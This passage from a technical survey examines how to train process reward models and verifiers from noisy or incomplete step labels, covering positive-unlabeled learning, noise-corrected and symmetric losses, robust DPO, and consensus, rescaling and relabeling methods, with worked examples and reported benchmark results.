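Other people's writing can also serve as the unlabeled set. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write like one user, with that user's texts as positives and other users' texts as the contrast. Results were scored by word overlap with what the user really wrote. On all five writing tasks, using the other users' texts as negatives scored slightly worse than ignoring them, while using the same kind of data with a non-negative PU loss scored better. For scholarly titles, the overlap score was 0.510 without other users' texts, 0.507 with them as negatives and 0.539 with the PU loss. The PU method also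 changed how training sets its neutral score, so the PU loss may not explain the whole improvement.

### Auditing a model judge

PU learning can also correct a judge's verdicts without retraining the judge. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks the better of two chatbot answers, and people have checked only some of the comparisons. The paper treats human-verified preferences as positives and the judge's other verdicts as unlabeled, since each may or may not match what a person would choose.

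The method, PUAudit, represents each comparison by the difference between the embeddings (numerical representations) of the preferred and the rejected answer. It then matches a fixed fraction of the unlabeled verdicts to the verified ones they most resemble, and reverses verdicts that match poorly. This fraction serves as α, and the researchers estimate it from how often the judge agrees with people on a held-out sample.

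With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. With Qwen2.5-7B it rose on four types, by 1.5 to 7 points, and fell slightly on two. With Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, it rose by about 3 points on two types and fell by 12 points on a third, which had only 172 comparisons.

The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because Mistral had agreed with people only 37.6% of the time on that type of question, which is worse than chance. Reversing every verdict would have given 62.4%, close to PUAudit's 63.5%. The embeddings also come from a reward model that other developers had trained on human preferences, so some of the improvement may come from what that model had already learned. The weaker results for Qwen suggest that the method helps less when the judge is already fairly good.

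### Why Monte Carlo labels break the premise

None of these studies trains a process reward model on Monte Carlo labels. PU learning suits such labels only in part. It can account for their many false zeros by treating zeros as unlabeled, but it also assumes that every positive label is correct, and some wrong steps receive positive labels because the completer repairs the error.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 steps are correct and the completer confirms 280 of them. Another 50 steps contain an error that the completer often repairs, and it confirms 31 of those, so about 10% of the confirmed steps are wrong. A perfect verifier accepts 40% of all steps and 90% of the confirmed ones. The unbiased formula estimates its risk as 0.08, which is the sum of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for rejecting confirmed steps and 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04 for accepting steps that the formula counts as wrong. A verifier that also accepts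 the 50 repairable errors accepts every confirmed step and 45% of all steps. Its estimated risk is only 0.05, so training would select it over the perfect verifier.

The X-ray study shows that such contamination also occurs without completers. A radiologist audited 20 training pairs whose original reports mentioned the finding. The version that mentioned it was clinically correct in 14 pairs, doubtful in four and wrong in two. The reports had often stated a finding with more certainty than the image supported.

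A stricter rule, such as requiring two successes in eight attempts, would confirm fewer wrong steps. The Qwen team found that stricter thresholds made its verifiers worse, but that experiment labeled the additional unconfirmed steps 0. With a PU loss they would only become unlabeled, so the result does not settle whether a strict threshold would help here. A stricter threshold would also make the confirmed steps come even more from easy problems, which worsens the SCAR violation. Correcting both kinds of error at once requires two error rates, and PU learning is the special case in which one is zero.

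Labels from rule-based answer checkers fit the method better, because most of the doubtful labels are rejections. The labeling rate still varies with how an answer is phrased, so the developer would have to estimate α separately for different kinds of answers, for example plain numbers and answers that contain words.

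## Loss functions built for wrong labels

PU learning corrects for missing positive labels but assumes that every positive label it has is correct. Research on label noise also allows for incorrect positive labels. Developers who know how often the labels are wrong can build the error rates into the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Otherwise, they can choose a loss whose minimum doesn't move when some labels flip. Papers call both approaches "robust", but the second protects against far fewer kinds of error.

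### Building the error rate into the loss

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the correction for error rates that differ between correct and wrong examples. Suppose a rule labels 30% of correct examples as 0 and never labels a wrong example as 1. As before, ℓ₁ is the loss when the target is 1 and ℓ₀ the loss when it is 0. We need a loss A for examples labeled 1 and a loss B for examples labeled 0 that average out to the loss on the true labels.

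A wrong example always gets a 0 and should cost ℓ₀, so B = ℓ₀. A correct example gets a 1 70% of the time and a 0 30% of the time, and should cost ℓ₁ on average. So

0.7A + 0.3ℓ₀ = ℓ₁, which gives A = (ℓ₁ − 0.3ℓ₀) / 0.7

The correction changes only the loss on examples labeled 1. At a score of 0.9, cross-entropy gives ℓ₁ = 0.11 and ℓ₀ = 2.30, so the corrected loss A is −0.84. This negative loss offsets the loss of 2.30 on correct examples mislabeled 0.

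Let ρ₁ be the chance that a correct example gets a 0 and ρ₀ the chance that a wrong one gets a 1. The general costs are

A = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ₁ − ρ₁ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

B = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ₀ − ρ₀ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

As the two rates together approach 1, the denominator shrinks, and training needs more data to average out the larger costs.

Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that only reweights the labels. With 30% one-sided noise, it multiplies the loss on ones by 0.65 and the loss on zeros by 0.35. The weighted loss is never negative, and it sets the right boundary between accepting and rejecting. The scores are no longer probabilities, though, so the method is better suited to a verifier used to accept or reject than to one whose step scores will be multiplied together.

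### The same correction as PU learning

The corrected loss and the unbiased PU risk are equal when both describe the same sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, 600 are correct and 420 are labeled 1. Summing A over the 420 steps gives 600 times the average ℓ₁ of those steps, minus 180 times their average ℓ₀. Each of the other 580 steps adds its ordinary ℓ₀.

The PU formula, multiplied by 1,000, also begins with 600 times the average ℓ₁ of the confirmed steps. It then adds ℓ₀ for all 1,000 steps and subtracts 600 times the confirmed steps' average ℓ₀. The 1,000 steps include the 420 confirmed ones, which add back 420 times that average, so the net subtraction is again 180 times the average, one for each correct step with a false 0.

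*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out that PU learning requires the class prior, while the noise correction requires an error rate. Here, either number can be calculated from the other, because 42% of the steps are labeled 1 and that share equals α times the labeling rate.

With cross-entropy, the corrected loss can therefore keep falling as a network memorizes the examples labeled 1, as the unbiased PU risk can. Natarajan and colleagues prove their result only for losses with an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks. The floor used in non-negative PU learning would help here too.

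Someone also has to supply the noise rates. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini and colleagues (2016) first estimate them from the noisy data, then train with the corrected loss. In *Peer Loss Functions*, Liu and Guo (2019) call needing to know the rates the bottleneck in practice, since estimating them takes clean labels, repeated labels or extra assumptions. Natarajan and colleagues tune the rates by cross-validation. For a verifier, cross-validation would require held-out labels from people, because labels from the rule that produced the training labels favor a verifier that repeats the rule's mistakes.

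### Losses that need no error rate

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, at every score, the losses for all possible labels add up to the same constant C. Mean absolute error, the distance between score and label, is symmetric. For a score r, the loss is ℓ₁ = 1 − r if the label is 1 and ℓ₀ = r if the label is 0, and these add up to 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since its two losses add up to 1.39 at a score of 0.5 and 4.62 at 0.99.

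Suppose every label flips with the same probability ρ. An example whose clean loss is ℓ then costs, on average,

(1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(C − ℓ) = ρC + (1 − 2ρ)ℓ

If ρ is below one half, the verifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With k classes and mistakes spread evenly among the wrong ones, the limit on ρ is (k − 1)/k. The theorem holds for any data, even if the verifier is too simple to fit the labels exactly.

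An ideal verifier trained with cross-entropy would also reach the right verdicts under this kind of noise. Mean absolute error has the practical advantage of limiting the effect of any single label. If a verifier scores a step 0.99 and the label is 0, the gradient with respect to the score's log-odds is 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.01 for mean absolute error. The smaller gradient protects a correct score from a wrong label, but it also slows learning when the verifier is confidently wrong. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that networks trained with symmetric losses usually underfit.

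Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise, which *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes as a smooth interpolation between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. If r_y is the score given to the observed label, the loss is

(1 − r_y^γ) / γ

It approaches cross-entropy as γ approaches 0 and equals mean absolute error at γ = 1.

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but softens the targets, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1. This discourages extreme scores, which makes the verifier less likely to memorize a wrong label.

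### One-sided noise

A guarantee for symmetric noise doesn't hold for false-negative labels. Suppose 42% of a group of similar-looking steps are labeled 1. If the labeling rate, the share of correct steps that are labeled 1, is 0.7, then 60% of the group is correct and the verifier should accept these steps, but if the rate is 1, only 42% is correct and it should reject them. The rate can't be determined from the labels alone, so a verifier trained with a loss that doesn't use the rate must make the same decision in both cases.

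*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states the general limit in its title. Liu and Guo's peer loss doesn't use these rates, so it needs some further assumption. For two-class problems, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) builds the noise rates into the loss when they differ between classes.

Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to unequal error rates for a bounded symmetric loss, provided that each class's error rate is below one half and some verifier can reach a loss of exactly zero on clean labels. They call the zero-loss condition restrictive, but symmetric losses still performed well in their experiments that did not meet it.

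The table shows the score that an ideal verifier would learn with each loss. It uses the easy and hard steps from earlier, plus a step whose labeling rate is 0.7.

| Loss | 60% likely correct, labeling rate 0.7 | Easy: 60% likely correct, labeling rate 0.9 | Hard: 90% likely correct, labeling rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Label smoothing (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
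| Generalized cross-entropy, γ = 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy corrected for 30% false negatives | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

In the 0.7 column, only the corrected loss gives the right answer. Label smoothing and generalized cross-entropy change the score without moving it across 0.5. Both keep the order of scores, so a developer who knows the labeling rate can still lower the cut-off afterwards, to 0.38 for label smoothing and 0.11 for generalized cross-entropy. Mean absolute error outputs 0 or 1, whichever label is more common, so lowering the cut-off can't recover the right answer, and best-of-N would have to choose among ties.

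Newer losses have the same problem. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* widens the family of noise-tolerant losses, but its guarantee still requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making other losses symmetric and reports promising results on uniform, asymmetric and natural noise. However, the guarantee that comes with symmetry is again for uniform noise.

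### Errors that depend on the example

The last column of the table shows that the correction for a constant rate also fails on the hard step. Using the test set's true average rate doesn't help. Across the 500 easy and 500 hard steps, 46% of the correct ones are labeled 0, and with that rate the corrected loss is the same whether the verifier accepts or rejects the hard steps. The PU formula fails in the same way, as the equivalence requires.

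The correction can fail even when both average noise rates are right. In the earlier example of a completer that repairs mistakes, 30% of correct steps are labeled 0 and 31 of the 600 wrong steps (5%) are labeled 1. With these rates, the correction trains the verifier to accept any group of steps in which more than 38% of the labels are 1. All 31 of the false 1s are on a group of 50 repairable errors, so 62% of that group is labeled 1 and the verifier still learns to accept those errors.

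If the noise rates are known for every example, the loss can in theory be corrected. Menon and colleagues give a loss that uses example-specific rates and reduces to the formula of Natarajan and colleagues when the rates depend only on the class. For the hard step, the loss for a label of 1 would be (ℓ₁ − 0.7ℓ₀)/0.3, but the 0.7 can't be determined from the labels alone.

### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

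Some theorems favor making no correction at all. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about each example with a ratio they call relative signal strength. With p for the true chance that the example is correct and q for the chance that its label is 1, the ratio is

(q − 0.5) / (p − 0.5)

or 0 if q and p fall on opposite sides of 0.5. It is 0.4 for the easy step and 0 for the hard one.

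Let ε be the share of examples whose signal strength is at or below a small threshold. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method trained only on the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 higher than that of the best possible classifier, plus a term that shrinks with more data. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an error rate at most ε higher, plus a similar term. In this sense, ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

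A nearly optimal method can still have a high error rate. In the test set of easy and hard steps, where ε is one half, the naive verifier was wrong 65% of the time, while the best possible error rate was 25%. By the theorem, no method can do much better against the worst possible noise. A developer who knows that most of the false labels are zeros, or can have people check some hard steps, may be able to do better because that isn't the worst case.

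Zhu and colleagues also identify when the noise is harmless. The best verdict is guaranteed to stay the same, whatever the examples are like, only if both labels flip at the same rate on each example and that rate is below one half. One-sided noise breaks this condition. If every example is clearly right or wrong, the true label only has to be more likely than the false one on every example. For naive labeling, this means a labeling rate above one half on every kind of step.

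They advise keeping the noisy labels away from most of the network. They took image features from a model trained without labels and fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. On a ten-category set of photographs, 40% of them mislabeled by people, this reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly below the best specialized method at 96.3%. On a set with 100 categories it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best earlier method, although strong features probably explain much of that lead. They estimate that a wrong category was the most likely label for at most 4% of images in the ten-category set. With a weak completer, the wrong label may be the more likely one for most of the correct steps in an olympiad problem.

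### Preference pairs with artificial flips

Preference data suit these losses better because a pair has no fixed positive class. Swapping the two answers reverses the label, and the reward model only compares two scores, so no cut-off needs adjusting. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that label errors favoring the first or second position affect a reward model in the same way as errors equally likely in either direction, at the average rate.

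Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the known-rate correction to direct preference optimization. With a flip rate ε, their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

[(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. An older variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), is label smoothing for pairs. It adds the reversed loss where rDPO subtracts it, and so leaves a bias. Rearranging the rDPO formula gives the ordinary DPO loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the reward gap between the two answers. Ordinary DPO pushes less on a pair once the policy ranks it as labeled, but this extra term keeps pushing. By their bounds, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, or 25 times as many when 40% are flipped.

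"Provably Robust DPO" trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews on 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels, and scored the reviews with a sentiment model. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88, DPO with label smoothing (cDPO) scored 0.83, and DPO with a correction for the flip rate (rDPO) scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. The paper also tested the losses on separate reward models, which were then used to train a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy scored 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 with clean labels.

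Nishimori and colleagues did not find the same benefit for rDPO. They first trained reward models to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger, then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers. The sigmoid and ramp losses in the table are symmetric.

| Loss | Digits, no added flips | Digits, 40% flipped | Llama win rate, no added flips | Llama win rate, 40% flipped |
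|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (logistic, as in DPO) | 89.8% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Not tested | Not tested | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Known-rate correction (rDPO) | Not tested | Not tested | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 70.8% | 61.2% | 59.5% |

The correction made no difference on Llama, even though rDPO was given the true flip rate. Random flips don't change which answer is preferred more often in a large enough dataset, so there may have been little bias to remove. The sigmoid loss already beat DPO by 3 points without added flips, so only part of its final 5.2-point lead reflects resistance to them. The digit experiment is clearer because the losses started close together and ended more than 10 points apart.

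Tests with one-sided errors are less favorable to these losses. In the X-ray experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, a noise-resistant version of DPO found fewer of the real effusions than ordinary DPO. Results were better in ImplicitRM, where Wang and colleagues removed approvals at random and found that the noisy-label method SelectMix about matched or beat the non-negative PU loss.

Later work drops the assumption of a single random flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate depend on the pair. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the preference probabilities as uncertain and trains against unfavorable values, which amounts to a regularized form of DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Its method removes or down-weights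 the K pairs with the greatest influence on training, and its bounds include the bias that removal introduces.

### Labels from weak models

Nishimori and colleagues say their theory covers label noise, for example from an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3. However, the theory requires the order of the two answers to be unrelated to their content, and this annotator's labels depend only on which model wrote each answer.

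In the earlier bullet-point example, the label is wrong in only 22% of the pairs with one right answer. But when only the wrong answer has bullet points, the label is wrong 82% of the time, and a verifier trained with a symmetric loss would learn to prefer the wrong answer in those pairs too. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to label errors that depend on the example.

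Monte Carlo labels cause the same difficulty. With eight completions per step, a correct step is labeled 0 more than half the time if the completer succeeds less than 8.3% of the time. On such steps, mean absolute error and generalized cross-entropy would push the score lower than ordinary cross-entropy does, as they do for the hard step in the table.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* models the noise in Monte Carlo labels as symmetric flips, though it states that the real noise varies from step to step. In this model, once a quarter of the labels are flipped, the size of a training update no longer depends on how uncertain the step is. The paper uses this analysis to choose which solutions to train on and does not propose a new loss.

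Researchers who train process reward models on completer-based labels, including Ding and colleagues, have mostly tried to improve the labels rather than change the loss. Xie and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy throughout and raised their verifier's average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 57.4 by correcting labels before and during training. They didn't test a symmetric or rate-corrected loss, so their results don't show whether a different loss would improve the verifier further.

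## Checking, rescaling and replacing step labels

Researchers deal with errors in completer-based labels by dropping doubtful labels, rescaling them, overwriting them, or avoiding the completer altogether. The labels include both incorrect 0s and incorrect 1s, and a method that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the other.

### Keeping solutions on which two labelers agree

Zhang and colleagues combined their two sets of labels for the same 860,000 solutions, one from Monte Carlo completions and one from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both find no error. About 40% of the solutions passed. If the completer fails eight times from a correct third step and the judge finds no error, the filter drops the whole solution, so the false 0 never enters the verifier's training data.

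Dropping a mislabeled step is much better than training on it. Of 1,000 steps like the hard step in the earlier examples, 630 get a false 0, and the verifier learns a score of 0.27. If a perfect judge removed the false zeros, 270 ones and 100 zeros would remain, and the score would rise to 0.73. The easy step's score would rise only from 0.54 to 0.57, so the two would be in the right order. Both scores would still be too low, because this filter removes only correct steps and removes most of them from hard problems.

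The judge is much better at recognizing correct solutions than at locating errors, so it can't be relied on to label the steps itself. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct passed 92.6% of the correct solutions but located only 38.7% of the errors. It should therefore catch most correct steps mislabeled 0, but it is less likely to catch wrong steps mislabeled 1. If the completer repairs a mistake and the judge overlooks it, the flawed solution stays in the training set with every step marked correct.

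On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on the filtered data did much better than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, which had an average F1 of 40.1, but only matched the one trained on the judge's labels alone, which scored 46.5. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the judge. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the filtered set is smaller, but both methods had to label all 860,000 solutions before the filter could run. Training on a random 40% of the judge's labels might also have worked as well. Best-of-8 accuracy differed little among the three verifiers.

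Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar verifiers on three million unfiltered examples, but after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels did much better than soft ones on both tests. With most of the false labels gone, hard labels are usually right, while soft labels still depend on the completer's ability.

The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on data filtered in this way, reached an average F1 of 73.5, higher than the 61.2 scored by the judge model that had checked its labels. The rise from 46.5 to 73.5 does not measure the filter's effect, because the released model was also trained on more examples and a wider mix of solutions.

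### Rescaling labels by the difficulty of the question

*SCAN* labels steps without a stronger judge. Ding and colleagues found that a completer makes fewer labeling errors on questions it can usually solve, so their method discards questions with a low success rate. To measure that rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training questions. Solutions with the right final answer become positive examples without a check of their steps. For each wrong solution, the same model writes eight completions from each step in turn, stopping at the first step from which all eight fail.

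The flagged step and the two steps before it get the label

min(c / s, 1)

where c is the share of completions from that step that succeed. Earlier steps keep a hard label of 1. Suppose the model solves a question half the time, so s = 0.5, and the first step with no successes is step 6. If three of the eight completions from step 5 succeeded, c is 0.375 and the label is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. If five succeeded from step 4, the ratio is 1.25 and the label is capped at 1.

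Step 5 gets a lower label because the completer tends to flag errors slightly late, so the real mistake may be in step 5 and three completions may have repaired it. Dividing by s keeps the label from falling just because the question is hard. A step that leaves the model's chances the same as at the start should get a label of 1.

In practice such a step gets a slightly lower label, because the cap lowers the labels from lucky samples but doesn't raise those from unlucky ones. If the true success rate is 0.5 both from scratch and from the step, the label averages about 0.86 over many samples of eight.

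This formula cannot correct a false 0, because if no completion succeeds, c is 0, and dividing it by any s still gives 0. If at least one completion succeeds, the hard label is already 1, and the formula can only leave it there or lower it. Compared with hard labels, rescaling can therefore reduce only false positives.

Dealing with false negatives requires discarding questions. A correct step that leaves the completer's chance of success unchanged is mislabeled 66% of the time when s = 0.05, but only 0.4% when s = 0.5. Discarding questions with low s removes many bad labels, but it also removes the correct work that the completer most often mislabels. The verifier then has to judge olympiad solutions from what it learned on easier questions.

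Selecting individual steps by their success counts has a similar drawback. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* treats each step's chance of success as a draw from a beta distribution and updates that distribution with the observed count. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one success in 16 attempts gives an estimate of 0.11, and twelve successes give 0.72. Dropping positives with few successes would therefore remove many noisy labels, but it would also remove correct steps in hard problems.

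Ding and colleagues report that their method raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted to find errors and 59.1 after training as a verifier on 197,000 examples. The gain therefore includes the effects of both training and denoising, and training on ordinary Monte Carlo labels would also have improved on the prompted score.

Two other comparisons are more informative. In an ablation on the larger dataset, the researchers began with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, then added soft labels near the flagged error, then rescaling. Each addition improved both ProcessBench and best-of-8 results. They also varied the range of steps given soft labels. A range of two steps worked well, while using only hard labels or only soft labels left more noise.

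Another experiment combined the method with filtering by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, using 100,000 examples with and without denoising. F1 was 60.8 with denoising and 52.5 without it, and best-of-8 accuracy was 70.3% and 69.0%, respectively. The 8.3-point difference in F1 is the best estimate of what the method adds, but it does not separate the effect of the choice of questions from that of the change in labels, and both verifiers used data filtered by a stronger judge.

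Denoising also reduced the noise ratio on ProcessBench from 56.2% to 19.1% for a Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for a Qwen completer. Much of that reduction presumably comes from leaving out hard questions rather than improving their labels. The Qwen completer's labels remained noisier, which fits the earlier finding that this model tends to repair mistakes on questions it can solve.

The method still needs a reliable answer key. Adding synthetic math questions made the verifier much worse, and Ding and colleagues suspect that unsolvable questions and wrong reference answers were the cause. When the key is wrong, correct completions count as failures, so even a strong completer produces false zeros.

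### Discounting successes that relied on a repair

Xie and colleagues target false positives more directly. In their reflection check, a language model reads each successful completion to find any in which the completer retracted the step being labeled, and they discard those completions.

The check needs an answer key and a judge, but the judge can be a small model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did about as well as a model with twice as many parameters, probably because detecting a retraction is easier than finding the mistake unaided. The check will miss a completion that avoids the earlier error without mentioning it, and it cannot correct a false 0 label.

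The researchers trained one verifier on ordinary Monte Carlo labels for 128,000 solutions and another on the checked labels for the same solutions. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3, though the separate accuracies in the same table imply about 47 for the second verifier. The completer was also the same, so the comparison isolates the check well. With that completer, label accuracy on human-annotated steps rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%, so a modest change in the labels can have a large effect on the verifier.

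### Relabeling with the verifier's own scores

To correct the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues use the verifier to revise its own training labels. After the first round of training, the verifier scores every step. If the score r differs from the current label by more than a threshold δ, r replaces the label. The verifier then trains on the revised labels, and the process repeats, with δ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. In the first revision, a step labeled 0 is relabeled 0.8 if it scores 0.8, but keeps its label if it scores 0.2.

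This can fix a false 0 if the verifier has learned from other examples that such steps are usually correct. Xie and colleagues argue that after the reflection check, a large disagreement between the label and the score is more likely due to a wrong label than a wrong score. But about 31% of the checked labels were still wrong on the human-annotated steps, and the errors are unevenly spread.

Relabeling can make the verifier worse when most correct steps of some kind have false zeros. The ideal score for the hard step in the running example is 0.27. The first revision keeps the labels of 0, because they differ from the score by only 0.27, but replaces the labels of 1 with 0.27. The average label falls from 0.27 to 0.07, and so does the verifier's score. The second revision changes nothing, and the third lowers the score to 0.02. The easy step's score stays at 0.54 throughout. This calculation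 assumes that the verifier gives all the hard steps the same score and learns nothing about them from other steps. A real network generalizes between steps, and the method depends on it generalizing correctly.

In the experiment, relabeling raised average F1 from 44.3 to 57.4. No verifier in this comparison was trained for the extra rounds on unchanged labels, so some of the gain may come from longer training. With answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average best-of-8 accuracy was 71.5% for the verifier trained on ordinary labels, 74.7% after the reflection check and 75.9% after relabeling. Taking the most common answer scored 75.8%. A single answer from the same model scored 72.7%, so using the verifier trained on ordinary labels was worse than using no verifier.

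Developers can also combine votes with verifier scores. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) proposes two ways to do this and reports better results in mathematics with a range of PRMs.

### Agreement among several weak labelers

Consensus filtering is harder in fields where no available judge is reliable. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, studied questions such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another in a given cell type. They had no expert labels for the reasoning steps, so they collected weak ones for 351,000 solutions. Qwen3-32B judged each step under three prompts, and three smaller Qwen3 models acted as completers. The majority verdict became the label.

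A completer voted "correct" only if at least about half of its completions succeeded, whereas the usual rule requires one success. The stricter rule makes sense here because the questions have two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would succeed at least once in eight completions more than 99% of the time.

To gauge reliability, the method then sorts steps by how much the labelers agree on the step itself and by their average agreement on the 20 most similar steps. High or low agreement on each measure gives four groups. The training set can draw equally from all four, or training can ignore the labels in some of them. Neither measure can detect a mistake that all the labelers share, and the labelers are all Qwen3 models.

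When the verifier was trained on 100,000 solutions chosen in this way, its best-of-8 selections had an F1 of about 64.5 on a cell type it had not seen in training, compared with 64.0 when it was trained on all 351,000. This F1 measures the final answers and is not the ProcessBench score. Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures gave nearly the same result with 62% of the step labels. Much of the data was therefore unnecessary, but a random 100,000 solutions might also have been enough.

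Other tests were less consistent. When a different model wrote the candidate answers, the selected sets did about 1.3 points worse than the full set. On linking genetic variants to diseases, they did better, with an F1 of 88.9 or 89.1, depending on the similarity measure, against 87.4 for the full set. But under one of those measures, the steps rated least reliable produced a better verifier than the steps rated most reliable, 89.5 against 86.1. Chan and colleagues suggest that the low-rated group includes some steps that are hard rather than wrong. A filter based on agreement would discard those steps along with the mislabeled ones.

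The verifier chose answers better than Qwen3-32B did as a judge, with an average F1 of 68.5 against 50.7. The labelers had seen the correct final answer when they labeled the training data, which probably explains part of this gap. The tests score only final answers, so they don't show whether the verifier became better at judging the steps.

### Learning from final answers without a completer

Another option is to discard the Monte Carlo labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels each solution in the *Math-Shepherd* data only by whether its final answer is right. After each step t, the verifier predicts the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. A solution counts as wrong if any step is wrong, so the highest p_t is a natural score for the whole solution. But when the verifier was trained with that maximum, it learned to judge only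 the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps.

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average, weighting each step's prediction p_t in proportion to e^(p_t/τ), where τ is a constant. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and τ is 0.2, the average is 0.76, close to the maximum, but every step still affects the loss. Training compares this average with the label for the whole solution. They report that the verifier outperformed others trained only on final answers, at locating errors and in best-of-N.

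This removes the completer's errors, but it counts a flawed solution with a correct final answer as free of mistakes. The paper also proves that, for a small enough τ, the loss is lowest when the verifier judges every step correctly. The proof assumes that no group of correct partial solutions is overwhelmingly more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. If the model never solves an olympiad problem, all its correct openings end in failure, and the guarantee no longer applies. A weak completer also gives false zeros on these problems.

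*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines final-answer labels with a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K, and allows for errors that a later step repairs. For each step, the verifier predicts a probability a of breaking a valid solution and a probability b of repairing a broken one. If v is the chance that the solution was valid before the step, the chance afterwards is

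v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b

Suppose the chance of validity, v, is 0.95 and the next step has a = 0.8 and b = 0. Then v falls to 0.19. If the step after that has a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, v rises to 0.75. A correct final answer is therefore compatible with a bad step in the middle, whereas the later repair would raise the bad step's Monte Carlo label.

The resulting verifier beat the Qwen team's released PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search (which extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising) and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. The two verifiers also differ in their starting model and training data, so these margins do not show the effect of the new method alone.

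*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses the answer key but replaces the Monte Carlo reward with one based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The new reward is higher for steps that move the model toward the known answer. On all four parts of ProcessBench, a verifier trained on this reward had a higher F1 than one trained on Monte Carlo rewards. However, the reward depends on the model that computes it, so a correct step that does not help that model may still score too low.

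### Training without labels or answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) relies on the mathematics a language model has already learned, without step labels or final answers. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step to mark it correct or incorrect, and reads off the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to each sign. If the probabilities of a plus after the three steps of a solution are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a first error at step 3 scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. No error scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22, so an error at step 3 is more plausible.

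The method scores about 13 solutions in one long text, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A verifier built on the same model is then trained by reinforcement learning to choose error positions that make the whole batch score well. If every solution is marked the same way, the score rises even when the marks are wrong, because the model can predict the repeated pattern. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the batch is marked wrong from the first step or entirely correct.

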